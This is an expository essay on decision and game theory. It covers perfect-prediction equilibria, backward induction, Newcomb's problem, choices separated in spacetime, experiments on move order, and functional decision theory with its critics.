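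The last player still chooses in the ordinary way. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim, 2022) uses a similar game in which the first player can stop at (2, 0), the second can then stop at (1, 3), and the first finally chooses between (4, 2) and (3, 5). Under backward induction, the first player again stops at once. The two principles eliminate (1, 3) and lead to (4, 2), because no one moving earlier would prevent the first player from taking 4 at the end.

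These games are also the usual illustrations of the backward induction paradox. Peter takes the first dollar because he expects a rational Mary to take the pot at $2, which she would do because she expects a rational Peter to take it at $3. But Mary gets to choose at $2 only if Peter has left the first dollar, which by the same argument a rational player would take. She might then doubt that he will be rational at $3, and the argument for taking the first dollar works only if she doesn't. Philip Reny showed in 1992 that common knowledge of rationality is contradictory everywhere in the take-or-leave game except on the backward induction path.

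Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker denied that it does. According to Joseph Halpern, both were right, because they interpreted "if the player reached this point, the player would be rational there" differently. The statement can be read as a counterfactual, or as one that is automatically true when the player never gets there. Asheim considers players whose beliefs about different opponents are uncorrelated, so they learn nothing about one opponent from another's moves. They can still learn about an opponent who moves more than once, as Peter does here. The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium avoids the problem because it requires no assumptions about what players would do at points the game never reaches.

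### Why exactly one outcome survives

In more complicated games, a player may have to use preemption several times before the second principle applies. In one example, Peter's first move leads to outcomes worth 1 and −1 to him, and his second to outcomes worth 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every outcome of the second move is better than −1, so preemption eliminates the −1. The first move now guarantees him 1, so preemption eliminates the 0 as well. All the remaining outcomes of the second move are better than 1, so he makes that move.

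Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy also give a faster method. At each point, we find the move that leads to the player's best remaining outcome, and the best outcome from any other move. We then delete the other moves, and every outcome of the chosen move that is worse for the player than the best outcome from the other moves. In the example, Peter's best outcome is 5 and the best he can get from the other move is 1, so we delete the other move and the 0. We then repeat this at the next point for the player who moves there.

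The three proved two theorems that Dupuy had conjectured in 2000. The first is that every game meeting the assumptions has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. At each point, the player's best remaining outcome survives, since no other move can guarantee anything better. Suppose that outcomes of two different moves survived. The worst survivor would belong to one of these moves, and since there are no ties, every surviving outcome of the other move would be better. The player would then have preempted the worst survivor by choosing the other move, so it could not have survived. Only one move therefore remains at each point, and following these moves leads to a single outcome.

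The second theorem is that this outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Suppose some other outcome were better for both. We eliminated it at some point because the player moving there could guarantee something better. The surviving outcome passed the same test, so it gives that player at least what they could guarantee, which is more than the supposed improvement gives them. Backward induction can lead to an outcome that is not Pareto optimal, as it does in both games.

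### Once Mary has the bread

When Mary chooses, she already has the bread. She no longer needs Peter to trust her, and by not paying she gets 2 instead of 1.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case with higher stakes, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller's car has broken down in the desert at night. The only other driver nearby would take the traveller home for a reward, which the traveller can pay only after arriving. The traveller cannot lie convincingly and never knowingly does what would be worse for them. Paying once home would be worse for them, so the driver can see that they would not keep a promise to pay, and drives on. The players rank the outcomes as they do in the assurance game, and the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium depends only on these rankings. In that equilibrium, therefore, the driver helps and the traveller pays.

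Suppose that the driver does help, and the traveller is now safely at home with the money. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping it, for the same reason that they recommend taking both boxes when the million is visible. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, says that standard decision theory requires people to give special weight to their perspective at the time of decision. From an earlier perspective, the comparison is different. Suppose that Peter correctly foresees Mary's choice with probability R, whatever it is, and trusts her only if he expects her to pay. Her expected payoff before he moves is then:

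If she would pay: R × 1

If she would not pay: (1 − R) × 2

If R is above 2/3, it is better to be a customer who pays. But once Mary has the bread, she compares 1 with 2, and R no longer affects the comparison.

*Contingent Free Choice* replies that if Mary had chosen not to pay, Peter would have known, and she would not have been in a position to choose. This answers the objection only if Peter cannot make a mistake. As with a Predictor that is never wrong, it is not enough that he happens never to make one. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, calls the related assumption that the players know everything relevant to the game "outrageously unrealistic".

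Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy point out that the players need only believe that they predict each other perfectly. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, suggests that this belief could describe honest people, who feel that others can read them easily, and young children, who lie badly because they assume everyone knows what they know. This may explain why some people pay, but it gives Mary no reason to pay if she knows her baker is an ordinary judge of character. Even if she first believes he is infallible, she may come to doubt it as she leans towards keeping the money, just as Gallow's chooser comes to doubt an oracle.

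Dupuy also gives a moral reply, proposing a rule modelled on Kant's ethics that one should never do something one could not have done if others had foreseen it. Mary would break this rule by not paying for the bread. Many people would accept the rule as a reason to pay, but it does not show that paying is in Mary's interest. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy also suggest that players who reject their kind of rationality could use the equilibrium as the basis for a binding contract. A contract would solve the problem through ordinary incentives, because Mary would face consequences for keeping the money.

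*A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* (Weber 2016) explains one-boxing without appealing to a second kind of rationality. In this account, the chooser assigns a probability to the order of the moves and takes one box if their confidence in the Predictor is above a threshold. Uncertainty about the order would not help Peter, because Mary can see that he has already moved.

### When being foreseen makes Mary worse off

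One-boxers can at least say that their way of thinking makes them richer, and so can Mary in the assurance game. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy checked whether this holds for every game in which Peter either stops or lets Mary choose between two outcomes. There are 18 such games if we count only how the players rank the outcomes. Backward induction and perfect prediction give the same result in 15. In the other three, with 2 as a player's best outcome and 0 as the worst, the payoffs are as follows, with Peter's first:

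| Peter stops | Mary cooperates | Mary refuses | Backward induction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |

The top row is the assurance game. In the other two rows, perfect prediction gives Mary her worst outcome. We can read the bottom row as Peter deciding whether to ask Mary for an expensive present. She would most like him not to ask, but if he does, she would rather refuse than give it to him. Peter would rather not ask than be refused. By backward induction, he foresees a refusal and doesn't ask. Under perfect prediction, he would not have asked if he had foreseen a refusal. Once he has asked, Mary therefore cannot refuse, and she gives him the present.

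She paid the baker because he would not have trusted her if she were going to keep the money. By the same reasoning, Peter would not have asked if she were going to refuse. But she wants Peter not to ask, so this is a reason to refuse. If she maximized her payoff using the theory's counterfactuals, she would refuse, because giving yields 0 and refusing yields 2. She gives the present only because the theory rules out refusing as inconsistent before she can compare these payoffs.

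Mary could instead follow the ex ante optimal policy, the rule she would most want to have committed to before the game began, given that Peter will foresee what she does. Under this policy, she cooperates in the assurance game and refuses in the other two. She gets at least as much as she would under either of the other methods in all three games, and the policy supports cooperation with the baker without requiring her to give in to every request. But it doesn't explain why she should follow the rule once she has the bread.

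### Payoff tables without an order of moves

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player sees the other's move, so nobody can preempt an outcome by moving first. Fourny extends perfect prediction to such games by supposing that the players are in separate rooms and each would have foreseen the other's choice. To find the resulting Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, we work out the highest payoff each player can guarantee and eliminate every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee. We then recalculate the guarantees from the remaining outcomes and repeat.

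Each of the twins, Dorothea and Theodora, can guarantee herself a payoff of 2 by defecting, which eliminates the two outcomes in which one twin gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 3 and defecting only 2, so mutual defection is eliminated too, and both twins cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same answer in 1983 by arguing that ideal reasoners in identical positions must reach identical conclusions, an idea he called "superrationality". His argument covers only symmetric games, so Fourny wanted a more general method.

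An equilibrium may not exist, however. Suppose that Peter and Mary want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the theatre and she prefers a concert:

| | Mary goes to the theatre | Mary goes to the concert |
|---|---|---|
| Peter goes to the theatre | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Peter goes to the concert | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Each can guarantee 2 by going to their own favourite, which eliminates (1, 1). Peter can now be sure of 3 at the concert, and Mary can be sure of 3 at the theatre, which eliminates (2, 2). In the third round, Peter can be sure of 4 at the theatre and Mary can be sure of 4 at the concert. His guarantee eliminates (3, 4) and hers eliminates (4, 3), so no outcome is left. Fourny proves that there is never more than one equilibrium and that any equilibrium is Pareto optimal, but this game has none, so perfect foresight does not determine where Peter and Mary meet.

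The assumptions also involve a trade-off. Fourny conjectures that players cannot know all the facts, see all the logical consequences of what they know, and be rational in every possible world all at once. In the 2018 paper, players lose some of their ability to see those consequences as they consider what would happen if somebody deviated. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass use a weaker assumption about rationality, under which players need not believe that they would still have been rational if they had deviated themselves. Their solution often, but not always, agrees with Fourny's.

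In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn also defends cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, using an equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on each other. He withdraws his earlier argument against backward induction in the repeated game because he no longer sees how to make it work. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) combines game trees and payoff tables in one theory that also covers players who choose at separate places in spacetime.

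## What it means for two choices to be simultaneous

Suppose Dorothea decides at noon on Earth whether to cooperate, and her twin Theodora decides at the same moment on Mars. Their choices are simultaneous by the clock. They are also simultaneous in the game-theoretic sense, which *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* defines as each player choosing without knowing the other's choice. They would still be simultaneous in this sense if Theodora had chosen a year earlier and sealed her choice in an envelope.

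In a third sense, drawn from physics, two choices are simultaneous if no signal could travel from one to the other. Suppose Dorothea is on Earth and Theodora is on Mars, ten light-minutes away, and Theodora chooses five minutes after Dorothea by Earth clocks. No signal travels faster than light, so neither twin could have heard about the other's choice before making her own. Physicists call such events spacelike-separated, and under relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about their order. Someone flying from Earth towards Mars at more than half the speed of light would calculate that Theodora chose first, and would be as correct as the twins. If Theodora waited fifteen minutes instead, a signal could reach her before she chose. The choices would then be timelike-separated, and all observers would agree that hers came second.

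| | Same time on Earth's clocks | Neither knows the other's choice | No signal could pass between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at noon, on Earth and on Mars | yes | yes | yes |
| Theodora chooses on Mars five minutes later | no | yes | yes |
| Theodora chose last year and sealed her answer | no | yes | no |
| Theodora reads Dorothea's answer, then chooses | no | no | no |

However, Dorothea could still know what Theodora would choose on Mars, even though no signal about the choice could reach her in time. A friend who knew Theodora well could have told Dorothea what to expect before Theodora left.

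### What each chooser knows about the other

Two choices can be related in four ways, according to *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*. Neither chooser may have information about the other's choice, either one of them may have it, or both may. We could set up Newcomb's boxes in each of these ways:

| Who has information | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Neither | The Predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the large box, which is opaque |
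| Only the Predictor | The Predictor learns the choice before filling the large box, which is opaque |
| Only the chooser | The Predictor tosses a coin, and the large box is transparent |
| Both | The Predictor forecasts the choice accurately, and the large box is transparent |

In the standard problem, the chooser knows nothing about the forecast, so the problem belongs in one of the first two rows. If an accurate forecast counts as information about the choice, the problem belongs in the second row, and the chooser in effect moves first. If only information that comes from the choice itself counts, the problem belongs in the first row, because the Predictor has learned about the chooser's background or way of thinking but has no access to the choice.

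A report of a choice already made and an equally accurate forecast of it are equally useful to the Predictor. In the game of matching pennies, Row and Column each choose heads or tails, and Column wins if the coins differ. If Row chooses at random and Column knows nothing about the choice, Column wins half the time. Wolpert and Benford consider a version in which Row moves first and an unreliable sensor reports the move to Column. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, Column can win 80% of the time. A forecast made the day before with the same accuracy would help Column just as much. But it matters to Row whether changing the move would change the report, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about this.

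The twins' dilemma belongs in the first row. Each twin knows that they are alike, but neither can make her choice depend on the other's. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to do this, which would put them in the last row.

### Moving the clock

Ignoring the order of choices often seems natural. In Neal's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each authorized a payment of $1 million to the other. On the morning of the payments, each discovers that she can replace the payment she authorized with one of $1,000 to herself. They act separately, and the payments go out later that day. Whether one has already made her choice makes no difference to the other.

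A longer interval between the choices does not change the arguments either. If Theodora chose a year ago and nobody has opened the envelope, or if she will choose next year without learning what Dorothea did, Dorothea still gets 2 more by defecting, whatever Theodora's choice is. The evidential calculation does not include the dates either. Cooperating is worth 3m to Dorothea and defecting is worth 5 − 3m, where m is her credence that they choose alike.

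The interval may affect m, since people change. If Dorothea's credence is 0.95 when they choose on the same day, cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 2.15. If choosing a year apart would reduce it to 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6, so an evidential theorist should defect. The date then matters like any other evidence of how similar the twins are. When the stakes are larger, even a very slight similarity can justify cooperating. Neal calculates that Alice should cooperate on evidential grounds if her knowledge of people like Sue is equivalent to having watched fewer than about 1,000 of them choose and seen half cooperate. Her own choice would then add enough evidence to justify giving up $1,000.

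The Predictor can also use Neal's gravitational field to slow the chooser's clock on the way to the second room. If a computer needs ten years to simulate an hour of deliberation, ten years might pass for the Predictor while a few minutes pass for the chooser. They would disagree about how long the walk took but agree that the simulation finished before the chooser began to deliberate. Neither the one-boxer's argument nor the two-boxer's depends on the length of the walk.

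The timing does matter if the forecast is made after the deliberation has begun, as it would be with Slezak's EEG signals, because the deliberation can then influence the forecast.

### A prediction made after the choice

Wolpert and Benford analyse Newcomb's problem without mentioning time at all. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and represent the reasoning of each by a Bayes net, a diagram of which variables depend on which others in a probability calculation. Let y be the choice and g the forecast. The rules of probability allow us to write the chance of any combination in two ways:

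P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Fearful splits the joint probability of choice and forecast into P(g | y), the probability of each forecast given each choice, and P(y). The Predictor's skill determines P(g | y), and the chooser is free to set P(y). If the Predictor is good enough, the chooser does best by setting the probability of taking one box to 1. Realist splits the joint probability into P(y | g) and P(g), and assumes that the chooser can choose independently of the forecast, so that P(y | g) is the same for both forecasts. The Predictor then sets P(g), and taking two boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, whatever P(g) is.

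Wolpert and Benford prove that Fearful and Realist cannot both be right about what the players are free to set. Suppose that R is 0.9 and the chooser takes one box with probability 0.5. When the forecast is one box, the probability that the chooser takes one is 0.9, and when the forecast is two, it is 0.1. The choice is therefore not independent of the forecast. In general, it can be independent only if

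R² = (1 − R)²

or if the chooser is certain to take one box or certain to take two. The equation holds only when R is 0.5, so the conflict arises even if the Predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Wolpert and Benford conclude that perfect accuracy is a "red herring", and that the problem does not specify which of two games the chooser is playing. Once somebody specifies it, the answer is clear.

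Wolpert and Benford also consider a chooser who may first select which game to play. With a perfect Predictor, Fearful's game pays $1,000,000. In Realist's game, the chooser expects $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability that the Predictor has filled the box, so it is better only if that probability is above 0.999.

The formulas contain no times, so they stay the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice. The algorithm could use data gathered later, or even observe the choice directly. Fearful would then worry that the Predictor will observe the choice accurately, and Realist would believe it is possible to hide the choice so completely that the Predictor can only guess. Wolpert and Benford think this version makes it more obvious that the two assumptions are incompatible.

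Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the Predictor has some skill. Two-boxers can accept this skill and agree that the choice and the forecast are correlated, as they are in the town of Norwegians and Italians. They need only deny that the choice affects the forecast.

Neal's objection seems correct, and it implies that the paradox remains after a change in the order of events only if the choice still has no influence on the forecast. Suppose that one Predictor watches the choice through a hidden camera and then fills the box. Another scans the chooser in the morning, before any deliberation, and in the evening, after the choice, runs a simulation based only on that scan. Both might be right 99% of the time, and Wolpert and Benford's formulas are the same for both. A causal theorist would take one box in the first case, because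 that choice causes the money to be in the box. In the second, the choice has no effect on the forecast even though it came first, so the usual argument for taking both boxes still applies (unless the chooser might be the simulation).

### Choices that no signal can connect

We can guarantee that one choice has no influence on another by moving them far enough apart. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, standard game theory and much of physics assume "strong free choice", meaning that anything correlated with a decision could have been caused by it. In relativity, anything correlated with a decision must then lie in its future light cone, the region that signals from it can reach. The forecast in Newcomb's problem violates this assumption because it is correlated with the choice but comes before it. The twins on Mars and Earth also violate it, because their choices are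 correlated even though no signal from either choice can reach the other. Fourny's theory of perfect prediction drops the assumption.

Fourny (2020), in *Games in Minkowski Spacetime*, gives each decision in a game a place and a time. If two decisions are timelike-separated, the later one arises only if the earlier one went a particular way, so the later chooser knows what the earlier one did. If they are spacelike-separated, each person chooses without knowing the other's choice. We then draw the game as an ordinary tree and group positions that a player cannot tell apart into what game theorists call information sets. Fourny describes the two familiar kinds of game as extreme cases. Players who choose in "different rooms" have only spacelike-separated decisions, and players who choose "in turn" have only timelike-separated ones.

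One of Fourny's examples mixes the two. Peter chooses 1 or 2. If he chooses 1, a choice between 3 and 4 follows, and if he chooses 2, Mary chooses 5 or 6. John, out of their reach, chooses 7 or 8, and if he chooses 7, Helen chooses 9 or 10. Peter gets a final choice between 11, 12 and 13 only if the earlier choices were 2, 5, 7 and 10. There are 14 possible histories. To draw the tree, we have to put either Peter's first choice or John's at the top, but either order works because neither knows what the other has done.

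As in simpler games, perfect prediction works on this tree by eliminating outcomes, and a player can eliminate them only at an information set that the game is certain to reach. This is why physical separation matters. If no signal can pass between the twins, both decisions are certain to arise, so both twins can eliminate outcomes from the start, and they cooperate as before.

Suppose instead that Theodora learns Dorothea's choice before making her own. She now has two possible decisions, one after cooperation and one after defection, and neither is certain to arise. At first, only Dorothea can eliminate anything:

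1. Defecting guarantees Dorothea 2, so we eliminate the outcome in which she cooperates, Theodora defects and Dorothea gets 0.
2. Cooperating now guarantees her 3, so we eliminate mutual defection, which gives her 2.
3. Defecting now guarantees her 5, so we eliminate mutual cooperation.

In the only remaining outcome, Dorothea defects and Theodora sees this and cooperates. The results, with Dorothea's payoff first, are:

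| | Ordinary game theory | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No signal can pass between the twins | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Theodora learns Dorothea's choice first | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

In ordinary game theory, separating the twins changes nothing, because defecting is better for Theodora whether or not she knows what Dorothea did. Under perfect prediction, Theodora loses everything by being able to see Dorothea's choice. She is in the same position as Mary when Peter asks for an expensive present, and it is just as hard to see why Theodora should comply. If Theodora were known to copy whatever Dorothea did, Dorothea would get 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so both would cooperate and get 3.

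Fourny's spacetime games also assume that a chooser knows about every earlier decision from which a signal could have come. This assumption fails for a sealed envelope from last year and for an opaque box that the Predictor has already filled. A tree with suitable information sets can represent these cases, but Fourny gives a counterexample showing that not every such tree corresponds to an arrangement of decisions in spacetime. Choosers can therefore be ignorant of each other's choices either because they are too far apart for a signal to arrive in time or because a choice has been concealed. The elimination method treats both cases alike, since it uses only the tree.

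Fourny assumes that the same agent cannot decide at two spacelike-separated places, because a person's life follows a single path through spacetime. By this standard, an exact copy of Dorothea on Mars would be a second player. But the assumption is about where bodies can be and does not settle whether two bodies that carry out the same reasoning make one decision or two.

### How people treat a choice they cannot see

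Game theory treats an unseen earlier choice exactly like a simultaneous one, but people may not. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky had students play a series of one-round prisoner's dilemmas by computer, each against a different person. In some rounds, the students learned what the other player had done before they chose. When they knew the other player had defected, 3% cooperated, and when they knew the other player had cooperated, 16% did. When they did not know, 37% cooperated. If their behaviour had depended only on what they thought the other player had probably done, the last figure should have been between 3% and 16%.

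This experiment varied what the students knew, so it does not show whether the order of the choices matters to people who know nothing. Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998), in *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared people who chose before the other player with people who chose afterwards. They reported more cooperation when the other player had yet to choose, and attributed some of it to an illusion of control. People can more easily imagine influencing a choice that has not yet been made, but in either order they cannot influence a player who never learns of their move.

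Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, tested the effect of move order in two other games where the players knew who moved first but could not see the move. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes a division of some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. In the weak-link game, three players each choose a number, and everybody's payoff depends on the lowest. Everyone does best if all three choose a high number, but a player who expects someone else to choose a low one should do the same.

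Earlier experiments had found that people in some games favoured the first mover, but this might only mean that they used the order to agree on whose preferred outcome to aim for. That explanation does not work in the weak-link game, where everyone prefers the same outcome. Weber and colleagues found that the order affected behaviour in both games, "but only weakly". They favoured the theory of virtual observability, that people reason to some extent as though later players could see the earlier moves. The effect may depend on playing repeatedly with the same people, since it disappeared when other researchers repeated the weak-link experiment with players matched at random for each round.

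Clock time alone seems to matter even less. In many online experiments, participants choose alone and are matched with partners only after everyone has finished. *No effects of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments* (Evans, Kogler and Sleegers, 2021) compared this arrangement with real-time play of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither being assigned a partner before choosing nor getting immediate feedback changed how much people cooperated.

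These results could affect the evidential calculation, even though none of them gives anyone a reason to treat an unseen choice differently just because it has already happened. If Dorothea knows that she is choosing first and Theodora knows that she is choosing second, they no longer face quite the same situation. If people who choose first cooperate more often than people who choose second, Dorothea should be less confident that her twin will do as she does. An evidential theorist should therefore care whether the twins have been told the order, but not about the order for its own sake.

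### Why the simulation has to finish first

Two copies of a person can play the prisoner's dilemma against each other and choose simultaneously in all three senses if they are in distant laboratories, start at the same moment by a shared clock, and exchange no messages.

The two choices cannot be simultaneous if one copy is a simulation that the Predictor uses to fill the boxes before the other chooses. Whatever speed they run at, the simulation has to finish before the original starts to deliberate, so the two cannot run in step. The choices are also timelike-separated, and a signal passes from the first to the second, because the contents of the box depend on what the simulation did. All observers, however fast they are moving, will therefore agree that the simulated choice came first.

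The two choices can therefore be simultaneous only in the informational sense, in that neither the original nor the simulation knows the other's choice when making its own. If the large box were transparent, the original would see the result of the simulated choice, and the choices would not be simultaneous even in this sense.

If the original and the simulation also cannot tell which of them they are, the chooser does not know whether the same decision has already been made. In game theory, the earlier and later positions are then in the same information set. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* simplifies trees of this kind by deleting the later decision and keeping whatever follows from repeating the first. This is harmless if the player follows a fixed rule and so makes the same choice both times. But if the player tosses a coin at each position, the two choices can differ, so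 the tree must include the second decision.

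## Copies treated as one decision

A simulation that follows the same fixed rule as the person it copies will make the same choice, even though it chooses first. The two choices can be seen as a single decision that takes effect in two places. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such a pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work out 6288 + 1048, both will display 7336. On this view, someone with a copy should make the choice that has the best results when both of them make it.

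### From superrationality to a shared computation

Hofstadter's argument for superrationality has the same form. Ideal reasoners in a symmetric dilemma will choose alike, so each needs to compare only the outcomes where everyone makes the same choice. For the twins, this means comparing 3 with 2. The argument does not cover Newcomb's problem, because the chooser and the Predictor face different decisions. Gary Drescher argued more generally that it can make sense to act for the sake of something the act does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares list his 2006 work among the forerunners of their theory. Drescher also devised the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

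In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed one method for both problems. It uses causal networks, which are diagrams showing how variables influence each other, and adds variables for the results of computations. The chooser's decision is one of these results, and other parts of the diagram can also depend on it.

Yudkowsky was responding to Nozick's challenge to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the academic gene. In his example, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, which protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers die more often overall only because most of them have the gene. A causal theorist who could make an irrevocable resolution in advance would resolve to take one box, because this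 would cause the Predictor to put the million in it, but would never resolve to give up gum. This difference is real, but it does not show that someone who made no resolution should take one box, since a causal theorist can value the resolution only for its effect on the Predictor.

Under the later theory, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between two systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence". Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, a different result would have led to different writing. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still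 be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

### The rule step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the chooser's credences, x for what they have observed, and E[V] for the expected value of the outcome. G is a diagram of what depends on what, and one of its nodes is the output of the chooser's decision procedure. The operation "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a node to some value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT uses do(Act = a), which changes only the physical act and its effects. EDT doesn't use "do" and instead conditions the chooser's credences on their performing a.

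FDT appears on both sides of the formula, but this is not circular because on the right it is only the name of a node. Similarly, people can refer to "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before adding the numbers.

In Newcomb's problem, with an accuracy of 0.99, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a node for the procedure's output, with arrows to the chooser's act and to the forecast, since the Predictor uses a model of that procedure.
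2. Suppose that the output is "one box". The act changes, and so does the forecast, except when the Predictor makes a mistake. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.
3. Suppose instead that the output is "two boxes". The expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.
4. Choose the act with the higher value, which is taking one box.

For Dorothea and Theodora, arrows run from a single node to both acts. If the node's output is "cooperate", both cooperate and Dorothea gets 3, and if it is "defect", both defect and she gets 2. She cooperates because she compares only these two payoffs and leaves out the payoffs of 0 and 5.

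EDT gives the same results here, but the two theories disagree in other cases. Suppose a woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 and explaining that it sends such letters only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she will not. Given the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites, so a follower of EDT pays. FDT recommends refusing, because her decision procedure affects whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites. If p is the probability of termites, a policy of refusing costs her $1,000,000 × p on average, and a policy of paying costs her $1,000 × (1 − p) more.

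*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents FDT as an answer to counterexamples to both older theories. The title refers to a traveller whom Death is waiting for. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. A traveller who follows FDT supposes that Death's appointment book would match either decision, and stays in Damascus to save the $1,000. A traveller who follows CDT and has reached stable indecision thinks each city offers about a 50% chance of survival. This traveller would therefore not pay even $1 for a truly random coin that Death could not predict, although the coin would raise the actual chance of survival from zero to 50%.

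### Writing on a distant whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a case involving exact copies to argue that CDT is wrong, without committing to FDT. In his example, a program runs in a deterministic simulation, so its state and inputs fix everything it does. Someone copies it, moves the copy far away, and shows both programs identical rooms with whiteboards. Each program can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money.

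Whatever one program writes on its whiteboard, its copy writes too. Even if the program could win ten million dollars by making the boards differ, it would fail. Carlsmith concludes that the program can in some sense control what appears on the distant board by writing on its own board. It can also make its copy send $1,000,000 by sending $1,000,000 itself, and he thinks it would be crazy not to send the money.

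This kind of control does not involve changing anything. If someone copies the program on Monday and it chooses on Friday, its state on Monday already determines the choice, and a stored copy of that state would choose the same way. But in a deterministic world, nobody can change the future either. If people still control the future by making the choices that lead to it, Carlsmith sees no good reason to limit control to what those choices cause.

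He also objects to the numbers CDT uses. Suppose the program is 99% confident that its copy will take the $1,000. The causal value of sending the money is then $10,000, and the causal value of taking the $1,000 is $11,000. But the program knows that it would get $1,000,000 by sending the money, not an average of $10,000.

A causal theorist can accept all these predictions. If both programs take the $1,000, the theorist will say that neither would have gained by sending money, because the other would have taken the $1,000 anyway. The distant program's state and inputs had already determined what it would do, and nothing could reach it in time to change that. The programs always match when both run normally, but the theorist is asking what would have happened if one had departed from its normal course.

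Carlsmith answers that outcomes in which the programs differ are impossible and should not enter the calculation. But if both programs are going to take the $1,000, their state and inputs make it just as impossible for both to send the money, so impossibility alone cannot justify discarding only the outcomes in which they differ. The relevant difference is that the program knows from the start that the two choices will match, but does not know which choice both will make until it decides. This is a good reason to compare only the matching outcomes, unless one already thinks that a choice should be judged by its effects. The causal theorist also has a weaker case here than in Neal's town, because no program with the same state and inputs chose differently and did better.

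Soares thinks that the procedure two copies share controls them both, rather than either copy controlling the other. This procedure may be much smaller than a whole mind, so two people could share one decision without being copies in any other respect. For example, they may follow the same few steps of reasoning in a simple game and reach the same answer. They would probably fail to draw identical pictures without communicating, because a drawing depends on many more of the ways they differ.

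Causal theorists have other ways to get the twins to cooperate. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) suggests making agents care about each other. If Dorothea valued Theodora's payoff as much as her own, cooperating would be worth 6 to her if Theodora cooperated and 5 if Theodora defected, while defecting would be worth 5 and 4, so cooperation would dominate. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes judging people as well as acts by their effects, so that defecting can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Neither suggestion implies that selfish twins should cooperate if someone has already copied them and nobody else will learn what they do.

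### When the result is already in view

Followers of CDT or EDT update their credences on what they observe and then compare the acts. A follower of FDT who sees a million dollars in a transparent box instead asks what would follow from each output their procedure could give for the input "the box is full". If the output were "two boxes", the Predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. If the Predictor's accuracy is 0.99 and the chooser would take both boxes on finding the large one empty, the expected values are $990,010 for taking one box when it is full and $11,000 for taking both. The chooser therefore takes only the large box and leaves the visible $1,000.

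MacAskill thinks the following case refutes FDT. Someone must choose between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right box costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, simulated them and put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that they would take the right one. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if their decision procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill objects that the bomb is there, and that people who know exactly what each act will bring should choose the one with the better outcome.

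The decision theorist Abram Demski defends FDT's recommendation to go left by judging the policy from before the prediction, when someone who would go left has almost no chance of meeting the bomb. Another reply is that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, FDT recommends going right, because a procedure can go left when it sees no bomb and right when it sees one. The objection remains strong if the simulation also saw a bomb.

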